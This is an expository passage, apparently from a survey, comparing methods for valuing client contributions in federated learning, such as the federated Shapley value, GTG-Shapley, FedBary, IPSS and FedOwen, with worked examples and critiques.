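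The clients could also build the test set by each donating some of their own records. If A donates a tenth of its 9,000 adult records and B donates a tenth of its 1,000 child records, the test set has 900 adults and 100 children. If each donates 500 records, it is split evenly. The donation rule determines the mix, so clients who disagree about the mix will also disagree about the rule. Each client also has a reason to donate cases that closely resemble its own training data.

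Clients could instead test models on their own data and report the results, but Chen and colleagues point out that such reports may be inaccurate. Other methods need no test data. One scores data by how much it reduces uncertainty about the model's parameters, and several compare clients' updates with each other.

### Similarity to the average update

An update is a list of numbers, so it has a direction. The cosine similarity between client $i$'s update $u_i$ and the combined update $u$ is

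$$\cos(u_i, u) = \frac{u_i \cdot u}{\lVert u_i \rVert \, \lVert u \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between a client's update and the group's combined update is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The server can compute it from what it already has, without training extra models. Because the calculation divides by the lengths of the updates, a large update scores no higher than a small one in the same direction.

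The weakness of this score is that it measures agreement with the average update rather than usefulness. Suppose three clients train a model with two parameters. A and B hold the same data and both send the update (1, 0), while C holds different data and sends (0, 1). With equal weights, the average is (2/3, 1/3), and its cosine similarity is 0.89 with A's and B's updates and 0.45 with C's. A and B therefore each get 40% of the total score and C gets 20%, although these clients had equal Shapley values in the duplicate-data game. A and B raise each other's scores because each pulls the average towards the update they share.

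Considering all the coalitions doesn't fix this. Chen and colleagues define $v(S)$ as the similarity between coalition $S$'s update and the whole group's update, and take the Shapley value. In this example, the shares are again 40%, 40% and 20%, to the nearest percent. The difference from the earlier result comes from the utility function.

In practice, similarity often does better than the example suggests. Chen and colleagues split tabular datasets among eight clients, scored the clients with several utility functions, and removed the highest scorers first to see how fast accuracy fell. Similarity was a strong substitute for test accuracy both when clients had different amounts of data and when they had different mixes of labels. Counting records worked well only when the amounts differed. Similarity became much less reliable when two clients flipped labels in 80% of their data, because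 the group's direction was then a poor guide to the right one. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* that attacks can distort other scores too.

*Fair Federated Medical Image Segmentation via Client Contribution Estimation* (Jiang, Roth and colleagues, 2023) also uses the cosine, but to reward difference. It scores each client as 1 minus the cosine between its update and the combined update of all the *other* clients. A client whose update points in the same direction as that combined update scores zero, on the reasoning that removing it would barely change the model. In the three-client example, A and B get 18.5% each and C gets 63%, so two published methods that use nearly the same measurement rank the clients in opposite orders.

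Rewarding difference can also reward a client with garbage data, because that data is different too. Jiang and colleagues therefore add a second factor. They remove a client's parameters from the shared model and measure the resulting model's error on that client's own validation data. A high error suggests that the client has something the others lack, and the method needs no shared test set. But if a hospital's labels are wrong, the others' model will also do badly on its validation data, so wrong labels can raise both factors. The client also computes the score itself and sends it to the server. *Federated Learning for Data Market* (2024) instead multiplies the same measure of difference by the client's Shapley value. That should limit the score of a client whose update is unusual but useless, though the Shapley value still requires a utility function.

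### One score per class

Tastan and colleagues argue that a single similarity for the whole network becomes inaccurate when the network is large, so their method, ShapFed, uses only the last layer. In a classifier, that layer is a table of weights with one column for each class. The server computes the cosine similarity between each column in the client's model and the same column in the combined model, which gives the client one score per class. Tastan and colleagues call these scores class-specific Shapley values, although the calculation uses no coalitions.

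One test used chest X-rays with two classes and five clients holding equal amounts of data. The first client had 40% of one class and none of the other, the fifth had the reverse, and the third had 20% of each. ShapFed, like Shapley values based on validation accuracy, ranked the third client highest and the first and fifth lowest. Similarity over the whole network gave the fourth client far too high a score. In a second test, on CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small photographs in ten classes), one of four clients held every example of one class. The other three had their lowest scores on that class.

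For the two hospitals, a list like this is more useful than a single number because it shows what each one is good for. But it only covers distinctions in the labels, so if adults and children with pneumonia have the same label, it won't show B's special knowledge of children. To get one number per client, ShapFed averages over the classes with equal weights. This choice of mix, which may be a good one, counts a rare disease as much as a common one.

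### Distance between datasets

Updates depend on the model and on how training goes, but other methods compare the data directly, before any training. The simplest measure how spread out a client's records are. Chen and colleagues describe one that uses $\sqrt{\det(X^\top X)}$, where $X$ is the table of the client's $d$ features. Copying every record once multiplies this by $2^{d/2}$, so a client with nine features could raise its value about 23-fold without collecting new data. A corrected version limits the gain from copies, but it ignores labels and was only a moderate substitute for accuracy in their tests.

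Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Valuation and Detections in Federated Learning*, use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average effort needed to turn one dataset into another. If $P$ is the client's data and $Q$ the target data,

$$W_p(P, Q) = \left( \inf_{\pi} \int d(x, y)^p \, d\pi(x, y) \right)^{1/p}$$

Here $\pi$ is a plan for which parts of $P$ to move to which parts of $Q$, and $d(x, y)$ is the distance moved. The formula uses the plan that gives the smallest value. For example, suppose half the target patients are aged 10 and half are aged 50, and a client's patients are all aged 50. Half of the client's patients stay at 50 and the other half move 40 years, so with $p = 1$ the distance is the average move, 20 years.

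Computing this normally requires both datasets in one place. Li and colleagues' method, FedBary, avoids that with an intermediate distribution $\gamma$ that lies on the shortest path between the two, so that

$$W_p(P, Q) = W_p(P, \gamma) + W_p(\gamma, Q)$$

The client computes the first part and the server the second. They don't know the right $\gamma$ at the start, so they exchange approximations over several rounds until $\gamma$ converges. To include labels, they attach to each record the mean and covariance of the features of all records with its label. A client's score is the inverse of its distance to the server's validation data. Li and colleagues justify this score with an upper bound on a model's validation loss, which is its training loss plus a term proportional to the distance and a small remainder. Validation loss is therefore sure to be low if both the distance and the training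 loss are small, but it can also be low when the distance is large.

If the server has no validation data, FedBary uses the Wasserstein barycentre as the target. This is a kind of average dataset, the distribution with the smallest total distance to all the clients' data. In a test with four similar clients and a fifth with noisy images, the fifth was farthest from the barycentre. That result is right for noisy data, but a children's hospital among four adult hospitals would presumably also be farthest away, even if its data were clean.

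Li and colleagues split CIFAR-10 among five clients in five ways and compared FedBary with exact Shapley values and several approximations. When the clients were identical, each got about 20% of the total score. When the images were noisy, FedBary ranked the noisier clients lower, while some of the approximations ranked them higher. FedBary was poor at finding mislabelled records because wrong labels barely changed the distances it measures. For ten clients, it took 2 to 4 minutes, compared with 3 hours 20 minutes for exact values. For a hundred clients, it took 21 minutes to an hour. For five clients, one of the approximations was faster, taking 33 seconds compared with FedBary's 1 to 2 minutes, but the 33 seconds exclude the time to train the model first.

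Duplicating a client's whole dataset left its distance almost unchanged (39.14 for the original, 39.18 for three copies). This protects against padding, but it also means that the amount of data barely affects the score. A more serious limitation is that FedBary scores each client on its own. In the example with ages, a client with only 50-year-olds and a client with only 10-year-olds are each at distance 20 from the target, though together they match it perfectly. A client whose patients are all 30 is also at distance 20. All three get equal scores, so the scores don't show that the first two clients complement each other.

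### Paying for fairness and robustness

All of these methods aim at a model that makes accurate predictions, or at data that should lead to one. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, asked whether the clients that help accuracy also help with other things people want from a model. Pejo scored every client four times, with a different utility function each time:

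| Property | Value of $v$ |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of test cases the model gets right |
| Group fairness | 1 minus the gap between two groups in how often the model predicts a chosen outcome |
| Tolerance to noise | Share of predictions that stay the same after adding random noise to the input |
| Resistance to attack | Share of correct predictions that survive a deliberate attempt to change them |

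The fairness measure is demographic parity. A model that predicts a high income for 30% of men and 10% of women scores 0.8. The attack repeatedly nudges an input in the direction that most increases the model's error, keeping the change within a small limit.

The experiments used census records (ADULT), photographs (CIFAR-10) and film reviews (IMDB), split among 4 or 20 clients either evenly or non-IID. Sex defined the groups in the census data. The photographs have no such attribute, so Pejo turned 5% of each class grey and treated the grey pictures as a group. The film reviews had no fairness score. Pejo repeated each ten-round experiment five times. The scores left out the first round, because the jump from an untrained model would have been far larger than any later change. Pejo computed the scores with both leave-one-out and GTG-Shapley, which approximates the Shapley value from a single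 training run.

No client came first on everything. Some that clearly improved accuracy did nothing for the other properties or harmed them. The table gives the rank correlation between the clients' accuracy scores and their other scores for non-IID data, where clients really differ:

| Data, clients | GTG: fairness | GTG: noise | GTG: attack | LOO: fairness | LOO: noise | LOO: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
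| Census, 4 | −0.16 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.05 | −0.25 | −0.03 |
| Census, 20 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.21 | −0.34 | 0.04 |
| Photographs, 4 | −0.10 | −0.32 | −0.39 | 0.05 | −0.37 | −0.42 |
| Photographs, 20 | 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.37 | −0.55 |
| Reviews, 4 | – | 0.31 | 0.24 | – | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Reviews, 20 | – | −0.02 | −0.01 | – | 0.11 | −0.06 |

Pejo concludes that the other scores are largely independent of accuracy, with correlations below 0.1 in size apart from a few exceptions. This is a generous reading, because 11 of the 32 GTG correlations and 15 of the 32 leave-one-out correlations are above 0.1 in size when the evenly spread data is included. All 11 of those GTG correlations come from the 16 with four clients. On photographs, clients that helped accuracy tended to make the model less robust. This fits the fall in the model's own noise and attack values, from around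 0.9 after the first round to between 0.05 and 0.3 by the end.

With 20 clients and photographs, the correlation between accuracy and resistance to attack is almost zero under GTG (−0.03) but fairly strongly negative under leave-one-out (−0.55). These results can't both describe the same clients well. A correlation near zero can mean that two properties are independent or that the scores are mostly noise. Still, none of the correlations supports using accuracy as a substitute for the other properties. The two kinds of robustness were positively correlated, with coefficients above 0.5 for four non-IID clients.

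It seems safe for a consortium to pay for these properties only in combination with accuracy, and someone then has to set the weights. Pejo designed the three new measures to be separate from accuracy, so a model that predicts a low income for everyone gets a perfect 1 on all three. It treats men and women alike, and neither noise nor an attack can change its answer. A client could therefore earn fairness and robustness scores by pushing the model toward the same prediction for everyone. The definitions matter too. Demographic parity would be a strange target for a model of prostate cancer, and Pejo expects that a different fairness measure or attack would change clients' scores.

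### Different columns, different models

Most of these methods assume that every client has the same columns and wants the same model. FedBary also assumes that all clients have the same columns. In vertical federated learning, where a bank and a shop hold different facts about the same people, a coalition is a set of columns. The server can't hold a test set in the usual way, because each test case is also split between the parties. Cosine similarity between the parties' updates is meaningless, because the updates concern different parameters.

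Marginal contribution still works here, because one can measure how much the predictions improve when the shop's columns are added to the bank's. *DPVS-Shapley* (2024) notes that one Shapley method for horizontal learning needed a separate successor, VerFedSV, for the vertical case. *Data Valuation for Vertical Federated Learning* (2021) avoids training a model. It applies the Shapley formula to conditional mutual information, which measures how much a party's columns reduce uncertainty about the outcome once the other columns are known. Two servers share the computation so that no party's data leaks. If the bank and the shop both record a customer's age, they split the credit for it, as A and B do in the duplicate-data game.

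*IP-FL* (2023) combines incentives with personalised models, where each client gets its own version, and scores clients by how much they reduce the loss on a set of test data. But clients with different models also have different ideas of a good test set. The natural score is then client $i$'s contribution to client $j$'s model, measured on $j$'s patients, so twelve hospitals would need 132 scores instead of 12.

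For the adult and children's hospitals, both of those numbers are zero because A's data doesn't help children and B's doesn't help adults. Neither owes the other anything, whereas with a shared test set they would have divided $10,000. With more hospitals, one could owe money to a partner whose data helped its patients and collect money from another whose patients its data helped.

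## How is a Shapley-type score computed from one training run, and do equal clients get equal scores?

Once the clients have agreed on what to measure, the server has to find the utility of each coalition. It can't use the classical method, because that takes a separate training run for every coalition and ignores the order in which clients take part. Wang and colleagues avoid both problems with the federated Shapley value. After each round, the server already has the parameters that every participant sent back, so it can average any subset of them and test the result without asking any client to train again.

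### Scoring one round at a time

Let $I_t$ be the $m$ clients that take part in round $t$, let $w_t$ be the shared model at the start of the round, and let $u(w)$ be the utility (accuracy, for example) of a model with parameters $w$. For each coalition $S$ of participants, the server averages only those clients' parameters to get a model $w_{t+1}^S$, and records how much better it is than the model the round started with:

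$$v_t(S) = u(w_{t+1}^S) - u(w_t)$$

A participant's score for the round is its Shapley value in this small game:

$$\phi_{i,t} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{S \subseteq I_t \setminus \{i\}} \binom{m-1}{|S|}^{-1} \left[ v_t(S \cup \{i\}) - v_t(S) \right]$$

A client that does not take part in a round scores zero for that round. The federated Shapley value of client $i$ is the sum of its scores over all rounds, $\phi_i = \sum_t \phi_{i,t}$.

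The usual four conditions hold within each round. The participants' scores add up to the round's improvement, $u(w_{t+1}) - u(w_t)$. Over all rounds, the utilities of the intermediate models cancel out, so the clients' total scores add up to the utility of the final model minus that of the untrained one. Linearity also holds for the totals. Symmetry is weaker because it applies only to clients that take part in the same round.

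The score also measures something different from the classical Shapley value. Every coalition in round 20 starts from the model that all the participants in the first 19 rounds built, so the score measures what a client added in that round, not how good the model would have been if the client had never joined. *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* points out that adding the rounds together assumes their gains are roughly independent.

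With ten participants, an exact score takes 1,023 tests of averaged models in every round. Wang and colleagues instead estimate the score by sampling random orders in which participants join. Their bound requires about 1,200 orders of ten tests each to keep the error below a tenth of the utility's range with 95% confidence. That is about 12,000 tests, more than the exact score takes. Sampling becomes worthwhile with larger groups, because the number of tests for an exact score doubles with each added participant.

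### Tests with 100 clients

Wang and colleagues tested the score on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Each round used 10 clients picked at random from 100. For MNIST, each client held 600 images, either drawn at random or, in the non-IID version, mostly limited to two digits. After 25 rounds, the model reached 97% accuracy with random data and 92% with non-IID data.

One test compared the federated Shapley value with a federated leave-one-out score, which removes one participant's update from each round and adds up the losses in utility. Twenty of the clients had some wrong labels (10% of their labels on MNIST, 3% on CIFAR-10), and the test measured how quickly inspecting the lowest scorers first would find them. The two scores did about equally well when the data was split randomly among clients, and the federated Shapley value did better when the data was non-IID. Wang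 and colleagues suspect that non-IID clients' models drift far from the shared one, which makes a bad client hard to spot from its effect on the largest coalition alone. The federated Shapley value was also better at finding clients that had planted a backdoor, meaning images that train the model to make a chosen mistake.

A third test was less favourable to the federated Shapley value. Wang and colleagues repeated the training with the same selections but left out the lowest-scoring clients in each round. On random MNIST data, removing clients by this value gave higher accuracy than removing them by leave-one-out score or at random. On non-IID data, leave-one-out gave higher accuracy when they removed only a small fraction of clients. They noticed that clients tended to score higher if the server had picked them throughout training, and that those picked only a few times were more likely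 to have negative scores.

That pattern is worrying because the server picked clients at random. Over 25 rounds, 100 clients share 250 places, so each takes part 2.5 times on average. The chance that a given client never takes part is $0.9^{25}$, or about 7%. About seven clients would therefore score exactly zero, the same as a client with useless data, even though the server never received an update from them.

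### Early rounds carry more credit

A client's score also depends on which round it takes part in. The scores in each round add up to that round's improvement in the model, and models improve faster in early rounds, so the same data gets a higher score early on. Wang and colleagues saw this on MNIST and describe the early contributions as inflated.

The duplicate-data game shows the effect. A and B hold identical data that can add 0.6 to the model, and C holds different data that can add 0.3. Suppose the server picks two clients per round, and each round achieves half of whatever gain is still available from its participants' data:

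| Round | Participants | A | B | C | Model's utility afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, C | 0.300 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.450 |
| 2 | B, C | 0 | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.675 |
| Total | | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.225 | |

A and B have the same data and each took part once, but A's score is twice B's. If the clients split $10,000 in proportion to these scores, A would get $4,444 and B would get $2,222.

A and B made the same difference to the final model, even though A's update produced a larger improvement in its own round. If A had missed round 1, B would have started round 2 with the full 0.6 still to gain and would have gained 0.3 of it, leaving the final model only 0.15 worse. Removing B from round 2 also makes the final model 0.15 worse. The round-by-round score gives A more credit because it doesn't account for what later rounds would have fixed anyway.

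Wang and colleagues fix this by normalising, which means dividing each round's scores by their norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) before adding up the rounds. In the example, the norm of round 1 is 0.335, so A's score goes from 0.3 to 0.89 and C's from 0.15 to 0.45. In round 2, B gets 0.89 and C gets another 0.45, so all three clients end up with 0.89. In the experiments, normalising made noisy clients much easier to separate from the rest and also helped to find the backdoors.

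After normalisation, the scores are no longer efficient or linear. The three normalised scores add up to 2.68, which is unrelated to the model's utility of 0.675. This doesn't matter for finding noisy clients. Rescaling the scores can make payments fit a budget, but it doesn't restore linearity. Normalising also gives a late round that barely changes the model as much weight as the first round, even though the differences between clients in such a late round may be mostly noise.

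Zeng, Tian and colleagues, in *Ripple Shapley*, try to follow each update's effect through the later rounds instead. They work with individual records and give each record credit for its immediate effect on the validation loss plus its effect after each later round, up to a fixed number of rounds. To find the later effects, they multiply the original change in the parameters by one matrix per round, approximately

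$$I - \eta H$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Where the loss curves sharply, later training mostly erases the change. Where it is flat, the change survives. These matrices are far too large to store for a real network, so Zeng and colleagues keep only the directions with the strongest curvature.

The whole calculation took about as long as training itself, while the federated Shapley value took about 100 times as long as training in the same comparison. But the clients have to compute the immediate effects and the curvature summaries themselves, and the server has to trust them. The method also gives A and B unequal scores. A's effect was 0.3 after round 1 and 0.15 after round 2, so it would get 0.45 in total, compared with B's 0.15. Zeng and colleagues claim symmetry only for records with identical gradients at the same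 stage of training.

### Identical clients, different scores

Fan and colleagues showed how far apart two identical clients can end up. They split MNIST among ten clients, gave the last client an exact copy of the first one's data, and trained for ten rounds with three randomly chosen clients in each. They repeated this 50 times and measured the relative difference between the two clients' federated Shapley values:

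$$d = \frac{|\phi_i - \phi_j|}{\max(\phi_i, \phi_j)}$$

In 65% of the runs, $d$ was greater than 0.5, so the less fortunate client got less than half as much as its twin.

The server picks exactly one of the two clients in a given round with probability $2 \times \frac{3 \times 7}{10 \times 9}$, or 47%, so some of the gap comes from one client taking part more often. But if every appearance earned the same credit, $d$ would exceed 0.5 in only about 30% of runs. The rest of the gap presumably comes from when each client took part and which other clients were in the same round.

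Before training starts, the two clients have equal expected scores because the server is equally likely to pick either one. Fan and colleagues argue that this "does not guarantee fairness at all", because the model is trained only once. Tossing a coin for the whole $10,000 would also give two hospitals equal expected payments, but the loser would be unlikely to accept the result as a fair division of what they had earned together.

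Equal expected scores would be a better defence if the luck of selection averaged out, which could happen over many similar projects but is less likely within one long project. If three of ten clients take part in each of 1,000 rounds, the two clients would each take part about 300 times, typically differing by only about 20. Their scores could still be far apart, because most of the credit goes to the first few rounds. If each round achieves half of the remaining gain, the first five rounds account for 97% of the total gain.

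The problem largely disappears if every client takes part in every round, which is often possible in cross-silo projects. Identical clients then have the same opportunities, and their scores should differ only because local training is partly random. Twelve hospitals that always train together can use the federated Shapley value without this worry, although exact scores require 4,095 model tests per round. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026), which studies clients that contribute random samples, leaves randomised participation in federated learning to future work.

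Fan and colleagues also call a score $\epsilon$-Shapley-fair if it meets symmetry, the null-player condition and linearity to within $\epsilon$. A null client, for example, may score at most $\epsilon$ instead of exactly zero. Since $\epsilon$ is in the same units as the scores, its meaning depends on their size. An $\epsilon$ of 0.01 is harmless if typical scores are around 0.3, but useless if they are around 0.01.

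### Estimating the rounds a client missed

Fan and colleagues address this by estimating what each client would have added in the rounds it missed. They define a utility matrix with one row for each round and one column for each coalition that could be formed from all $n$ clients, not just the round's participants. The entry in row $t$ and column $S$ is $v_t(S)$, the improvement that coalition $S$ would have made in round $t$. With the whole matrix, the server could compute a Shapley value for every client in every round, and being left out of a round would no longer lower a client's score.

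The server sees only a small part of the matrix. With ten clients there are 1,024 columns, counting the empty coalition, and a round with three participants fills in eight of them. To fill in the rest, Fan and colleagues rely on the matrix being nearly low-rank, which means a few underlying patterns explain almost all of it. We can expect this because clients with similar data make similar improvements, so many columns resemble each other, and because the model changes gradually, so neighbouring rows do too.

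They prove a theorem based on the second reason. If the loss is convex, and neither it nor its gradient changes too abruptly, then how far the model moved in a round and how much the learning rate changed together limit the difference between two neighbouring rows. The rows can therefore be sorted into groups whose members all lie within $\epsilon$ of each other, and the rank needed for accuracy $\epsilon$ is at most the number of groups. With a stronger convexity condition and a suitably shrinking learning rate, this rank grows only as $\log(T)/\epsilon$ over $T$ rounds, regardless of the number of clients.

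The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, the models that most people train, because they aren't convex. Fan and colleagues tested them directly by computing every client's update in each of 100 rounds, which gave complete matrices for ten clients. A few patterns dominated the matrices for a logistic regression and for two kinds of neural network.

The method for filling in the gaps comes from recommender systems, which predict how a viewer would rate a film from the ratings that viewers have given so far. Each round gets a short list of numbers $a_t$, and each coalition gets a list $b_S$ of the same length. The server chooses them so that the products $a_t \cdot b_S$ match the entries it has seen:

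$$\min_{a,\,b} \; \sum_t \sum_{S \subseteq I_t} \left( v_t(S) - a_t \cdot b_S \right)^2 + \lambda \left( \sum_t \lVert a_t \rVert^2 + \sum_S \lVert b_S \rVert^2 \right)$$

The term with $\lambda$ discourages large numbers, which would fit the known entries too closely. The length of the lists matters for the same reason: short lists miss real patterns, and long ones fit noise. The completed federated Shapley value is then the ordinary Shapley formula applied to the filled-in matrix and summed over rounds:

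$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_t \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} a_t \cdot \left( b_{S \cup \{i\}} - b_S \right)$$

None of this works for a client the server has never heard from, because every column that includes that client would be empty. Fan and colleagues therefore require all clients to take part in the first round. That round takes as much communication as $n/m$ ordinary rounds, rounded up, which is four rounds if three of ten clients normally take part, or ten rounds if ten of a hundred do. Organisations can manage this easily, but it is close to impossible for phones, since many are offline at any moment.

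Including every client in the first round also improves fairness by itself, because clients usually earn the most credit in that round. In the example above, A and B would have earned 0.15 each if A, B and C had all taken part in round 1.

### How good is the fairness guarantee?

Let $\delta$ be the largest total absolute error in any column, summed over all rounds. Fan and colleagues prove that the completed score is $(4\delta/n)$-Shapley-fair, provided the matrices for the separate tasks in the linearity condition are filled in equally well. If the matrix is recovered perfectly, identical clients get identical scores.

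The division by $n$ is a mistake. The proof bounds the error in one client's score by

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} 2\delta$$

and then treats the sum of the weights as if it were 1. In fact the weights add up to 1 for each coalition size, and there are $n$ sizes, so they add up to $n$ and cancel the $1/n$ in front. The error in a score can be as large as $2\delta$, and the argument gives a bound of $4\delta$. A case with three clients confirms that the printed bound is too small. Suppose $i$ and $j$ are equal, but the filled-in matrix overestimates each coalition with $i$ and without $j$ by $\delta$, and underestimates each coalition with $j$ and without $i$ by the same amount. Their scores then differ by $2\delta$, which is more than $4\delta/3$.

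The correction makes the guarantee much weaker. If the entries are off by 0.001 on average over 100 rounds, $\delta$ is 0.1. For ten clients, the printed bound would be 0.04, but the correct one is 0.4, which is larger than most clients' scores in a game where the total can't exceed 1. The theorem still shows that better completion leads to fairer scores. But in a real project the server can't calculate $\delta$, because it doesn't know the missing entries, so a client can't use the bound to find out how unfair its own score might be.

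The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. When Fan and colleagues repeated the test with identical clients on four datasets, the completed scores were closer together than the federated Shapley values across the whole range of differences. In another test, they added noise to between 0% and 45% of each of ten clients' data. The completed scores ranked the clients by noise better than the federated Shapley value did, and almost as well as scores from the full matrix. In a test with 100 clients, ten of which had 30% wrong labels, the completed scores usually identified more of those ten than the federated Shapley value did. Both methods improved as more clients took part in each round. The full matrix is a natural benchmark, but it describes only one training run, so these tests don't show whether the scores agree with full retraining.

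With more than a few clients, the matrix becomes too large; a hundred clients would need about $10^{30}$ columns. Fan and colleagues therefore draw on the order of $n \log n$ random joining orders and keep only the columns for coalitions that occur in them. This requires roughly $n/m$ times as many model tests as a sampled federated Shapley value. When 30% of the clients took part in each round, the completed score took about three times as long to compute.

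Sampling clients also leaves less evidence for the scores. With 100 clients, ten participants per round and 460 random orders of clients, a later round would provide data on about 46 of the single-client coalitions that begin those orders, four of the pairs and usually none of the triples. How clients' updates interact would have to be inferred almost entirely from the one round in which every client took part.

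### Testing fewer models

Other researchers have focused on speed. Song, Tong and Wei proposed an early scheme, the contribution index, in 2019. *GTG-Shapley* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes its two versions. The one-round version stores all the updates, rebuilds a model for each coalition after training, and computes one Shapley value. The multi-round version rebuilds the models and computes a Shapley value in every round, then adds up the results, much like the federated Shapley value. A later variant gives less weight to late rounds and skips those whose weight falls below a threshold.

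Liu and colleagues found that testing the rebuilt models took about 98.5% of the time in the multi-round version. Their method, GTG-Shapley, reduces the number of tests in three ways:

- If a round barely changes the model's utility, every client scores zero for that round.
- Otherwise the server adds clients in a random order, and it stops once the partial group's utility is close to that of the full group. The remaining clients get zero for that order.
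- The clients take turns in the first few positions, so that none of them is always near the end, where contributions look small.

On MNIST with ten clients, GTG-Shapley was 7.4 times as fast as the best competing method when all clients had similar data. In four of five settings, its scores were within 0.01 of the Shapley values computed by retraining. The exception was the setting where clients held different digits.

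The shortcuts can give wrong scores when clients have opposite effects. If one client would raise accuracy by 5 points and another would lower it by 5, the group without these two has the same utility as the full group, so the server would stop there and give both clients zero. Every client in a round can get zero for the same reason.

*Efficient Data Valuation Approximation in Federated Learning* proposes a different method, IPSS, which concentrates on small coalitions. In a test with ten clients and FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters sorted by writer, coalitions of at most two clients were enough to get within 1% of the exact Shapley values. The paper gives two reasons. The first is that a client adds little to a group that already has plenty of data, which is often true. The second is the very small weight that the Shapley formula gives each medium-sized coalition. But there are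 so many of these coalitions that each size has the same total weight, so the small individual weights don't justify leaving them out.

Given a budget of coalitions, IPSS evaluates every coalition up to the largest size that fits, then uses the rest of the budget for a balanced sample of the next size. With ten clients and a budget of 32, it evaluates the untrained model, all ten single clients and about 20 of the 45 pairs. Each client's score is then largely a tenth of what it can achieve alone. This approximates the Shapley value well if any one client's data can produce a decent model. If the model were useless until three clients had joined, every client would score zero.

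Unlike the other methods here, IPSS doesn't work from a single run. It trains a new model for each coalition in its budget. It was still the fastest in this comparison on FEMNIST with ten clients, where the other methods spent their time testing rebuilt models:

| Method | Time, simple network | Error | Time, convolutional network | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, with retraining | 26.7 hours | 0 | 11.1 hours | 0 |
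| One-round | 24 minutes | 3.09 | 11 minutes | 0.76 |
| Multi-round with decaying weights | 63 minutes | 0.83 | 42 minutes | 0.71 |
| GTG-Shapley | 18 minutes | 0.85 | 11 minutes | 0.75 |
| IPSS | 9 minutes | 0.02 | 4 minutes | 0.02 |

The error is the distance between the vectors of estimated and exact scores, divided by the length of the exact vector. Scoring every client zero would give an error of 1, so 0.85 is a poor result, and it is hard to reconcile with the close match that Liu and colleagues reported for GTG-Shapley on MNIST. Part of the explanation may be that this error includes differences in scale. If a method halved every score, its error would be 0.5, but each client's share of a budget would still be exactly right. IPSS also did poorly in one case, with an error of 0.49 for six clients and the simple network, where it could evaluate only eight coalitions.

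Exact scores are infeasible to compute with 100 clients. The researchers instead gave some clients no data and others copies of another client's data, then measured how far the scores departed from the null-player condition (clients with no data score zero) and the symmetry condition (clients with identical data score equally). IPSS departed least from these conditions among the methods they compared.

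### Estimating from random groups

KhademSohi, Hemmati and colleagues (2025), in *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning*, return to the updates from a single run. Their method, FedOwen, uses a formula that Guillermo Owen published in 1972. Let every other client join a group independently with probability $q$, and let $e_i(q)$ be what client $i$ adds to that group on average. The Shapley value is the average of this over all values of $q$:

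$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 e_i(q)\, dq$$

In the duplicate-data game, A adds 0.6 if B is absent and nothing if B is present, so $e_A(q) = 0.6(1 - q)$. The average over $q$ is 0.3, which is A's Shapley value.

FedOwen replaces the integral with a few equally spaced values of $q$, samples groups at each, and stops adding clients to a group when little utility remains to be gained. KhademSohi and colleagues call the estimate unbiased, but their main experiments use only two values, $q = 0.5$ and $q = 1$. For A these give 0.3 and 0, which average to 0.15, half the correct score. C adds 0.3 at every $q$, so its score is still 0.3, twice A's. Their pseudocode differs from the formula because it credits only clients included in the random draw. In the same game it would give A and B about 0.26 each and C about 0.23. Both versions treat A and B equally, but neither produces the Shapley value.

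A round of scoring took about 0.2 seconds for ten clients. KhademSohi and colleagues don't report the error against exact Shapley values, but they let the server choose and weight clients by their scores and compared the accuracy of the final models. They gave each scoring method the same number of model tests, with 100 clients and ten participants per round. FedOwen had the highest accuracy in 28 of 30 settings, but in 23 of the 30 it led ordinary random-order sampling by less than one percentage point or fell slightly behind it. These results show how useful the scores are for choosing clients, but are little evidence of whether they would divide money fairly.

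The selection problem also returns when the server chooses clients by score. If one of two identical clients does badly in its first round, the server picks it less often afterwards. KhademSohi and colleagues limit this by choosing clients at random a tenth of the time and adding a bonus for those that have rarely taken part.

The newest of these methods groups the clients before it scores them. Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Heroes*, compress each client's gradient to one or two thousand numbers with a random projection that roughly preserves distances, then sort the clients into about $\sqrt{n}$ clusters with similar gradients. They estimate a Shapley value for each cluster from 50 random orders. Within a cluster, they divide the credit by how well each client's gradient agrees with the gradient on the server's validation data, and clients whose gradients point the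 wrong way get no credit.

With 16 clients, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.985 with exact Shapley values computed from all 65,536 coalitions, compared with 0.81 for GTG-Shapley. They took half a second to compute instead of about five hours. With chest X-rays from 100 simulated hospitals, they took 14 seconds, while the long sampling run used as the reference took more than five hours.

Clients with identical gradients land in the same cluster and get the same score, so symmetry holds exactly for them, but it holds only approximately across clusters. Clients that are very similar but not identical may get quite different scores, because credit within a cluster grows exponentially with the agreement score. At Cheng and colleagues' setting, a client whose agreement score is 0.25 higher than another's gets 148 times as much credit, and a difference of only 0.035 doubles the credit. Randomness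 in local training could produce a difference that large between two hospitals with nearly the same data, and the high rank correlation wouldn't reveal it.

All of these methods require individual clients' updates. This includes IPSS, because the server learns exactly what a client's data did to the model from a training run with only that client. Wang and colleagues describe federated learning as a process in which the server collects only an aggregate of the updates, but their algorithm takes each participant's parameters as input. If the clients use secure aggregation, as *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) assumes, the server can build the model from all of a round's participants but not from any smaller coalition. It would then have only one of the 1,023 utilities that an exact score for ten participants requires.

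## How should scores be turned into payments, models or influence?

Once the server has scored every client, someone still has to decide how to reward each one. The reward can be money, a better or worse copy of the model, or more weight when the server averages the updates.

### Dividing a budget

With a fixed budget $B$, the simplest rule pays each client in proportion to its score:

$$p_i = B\,\frac{\phi_i}{\sum_j \phi_j}$$

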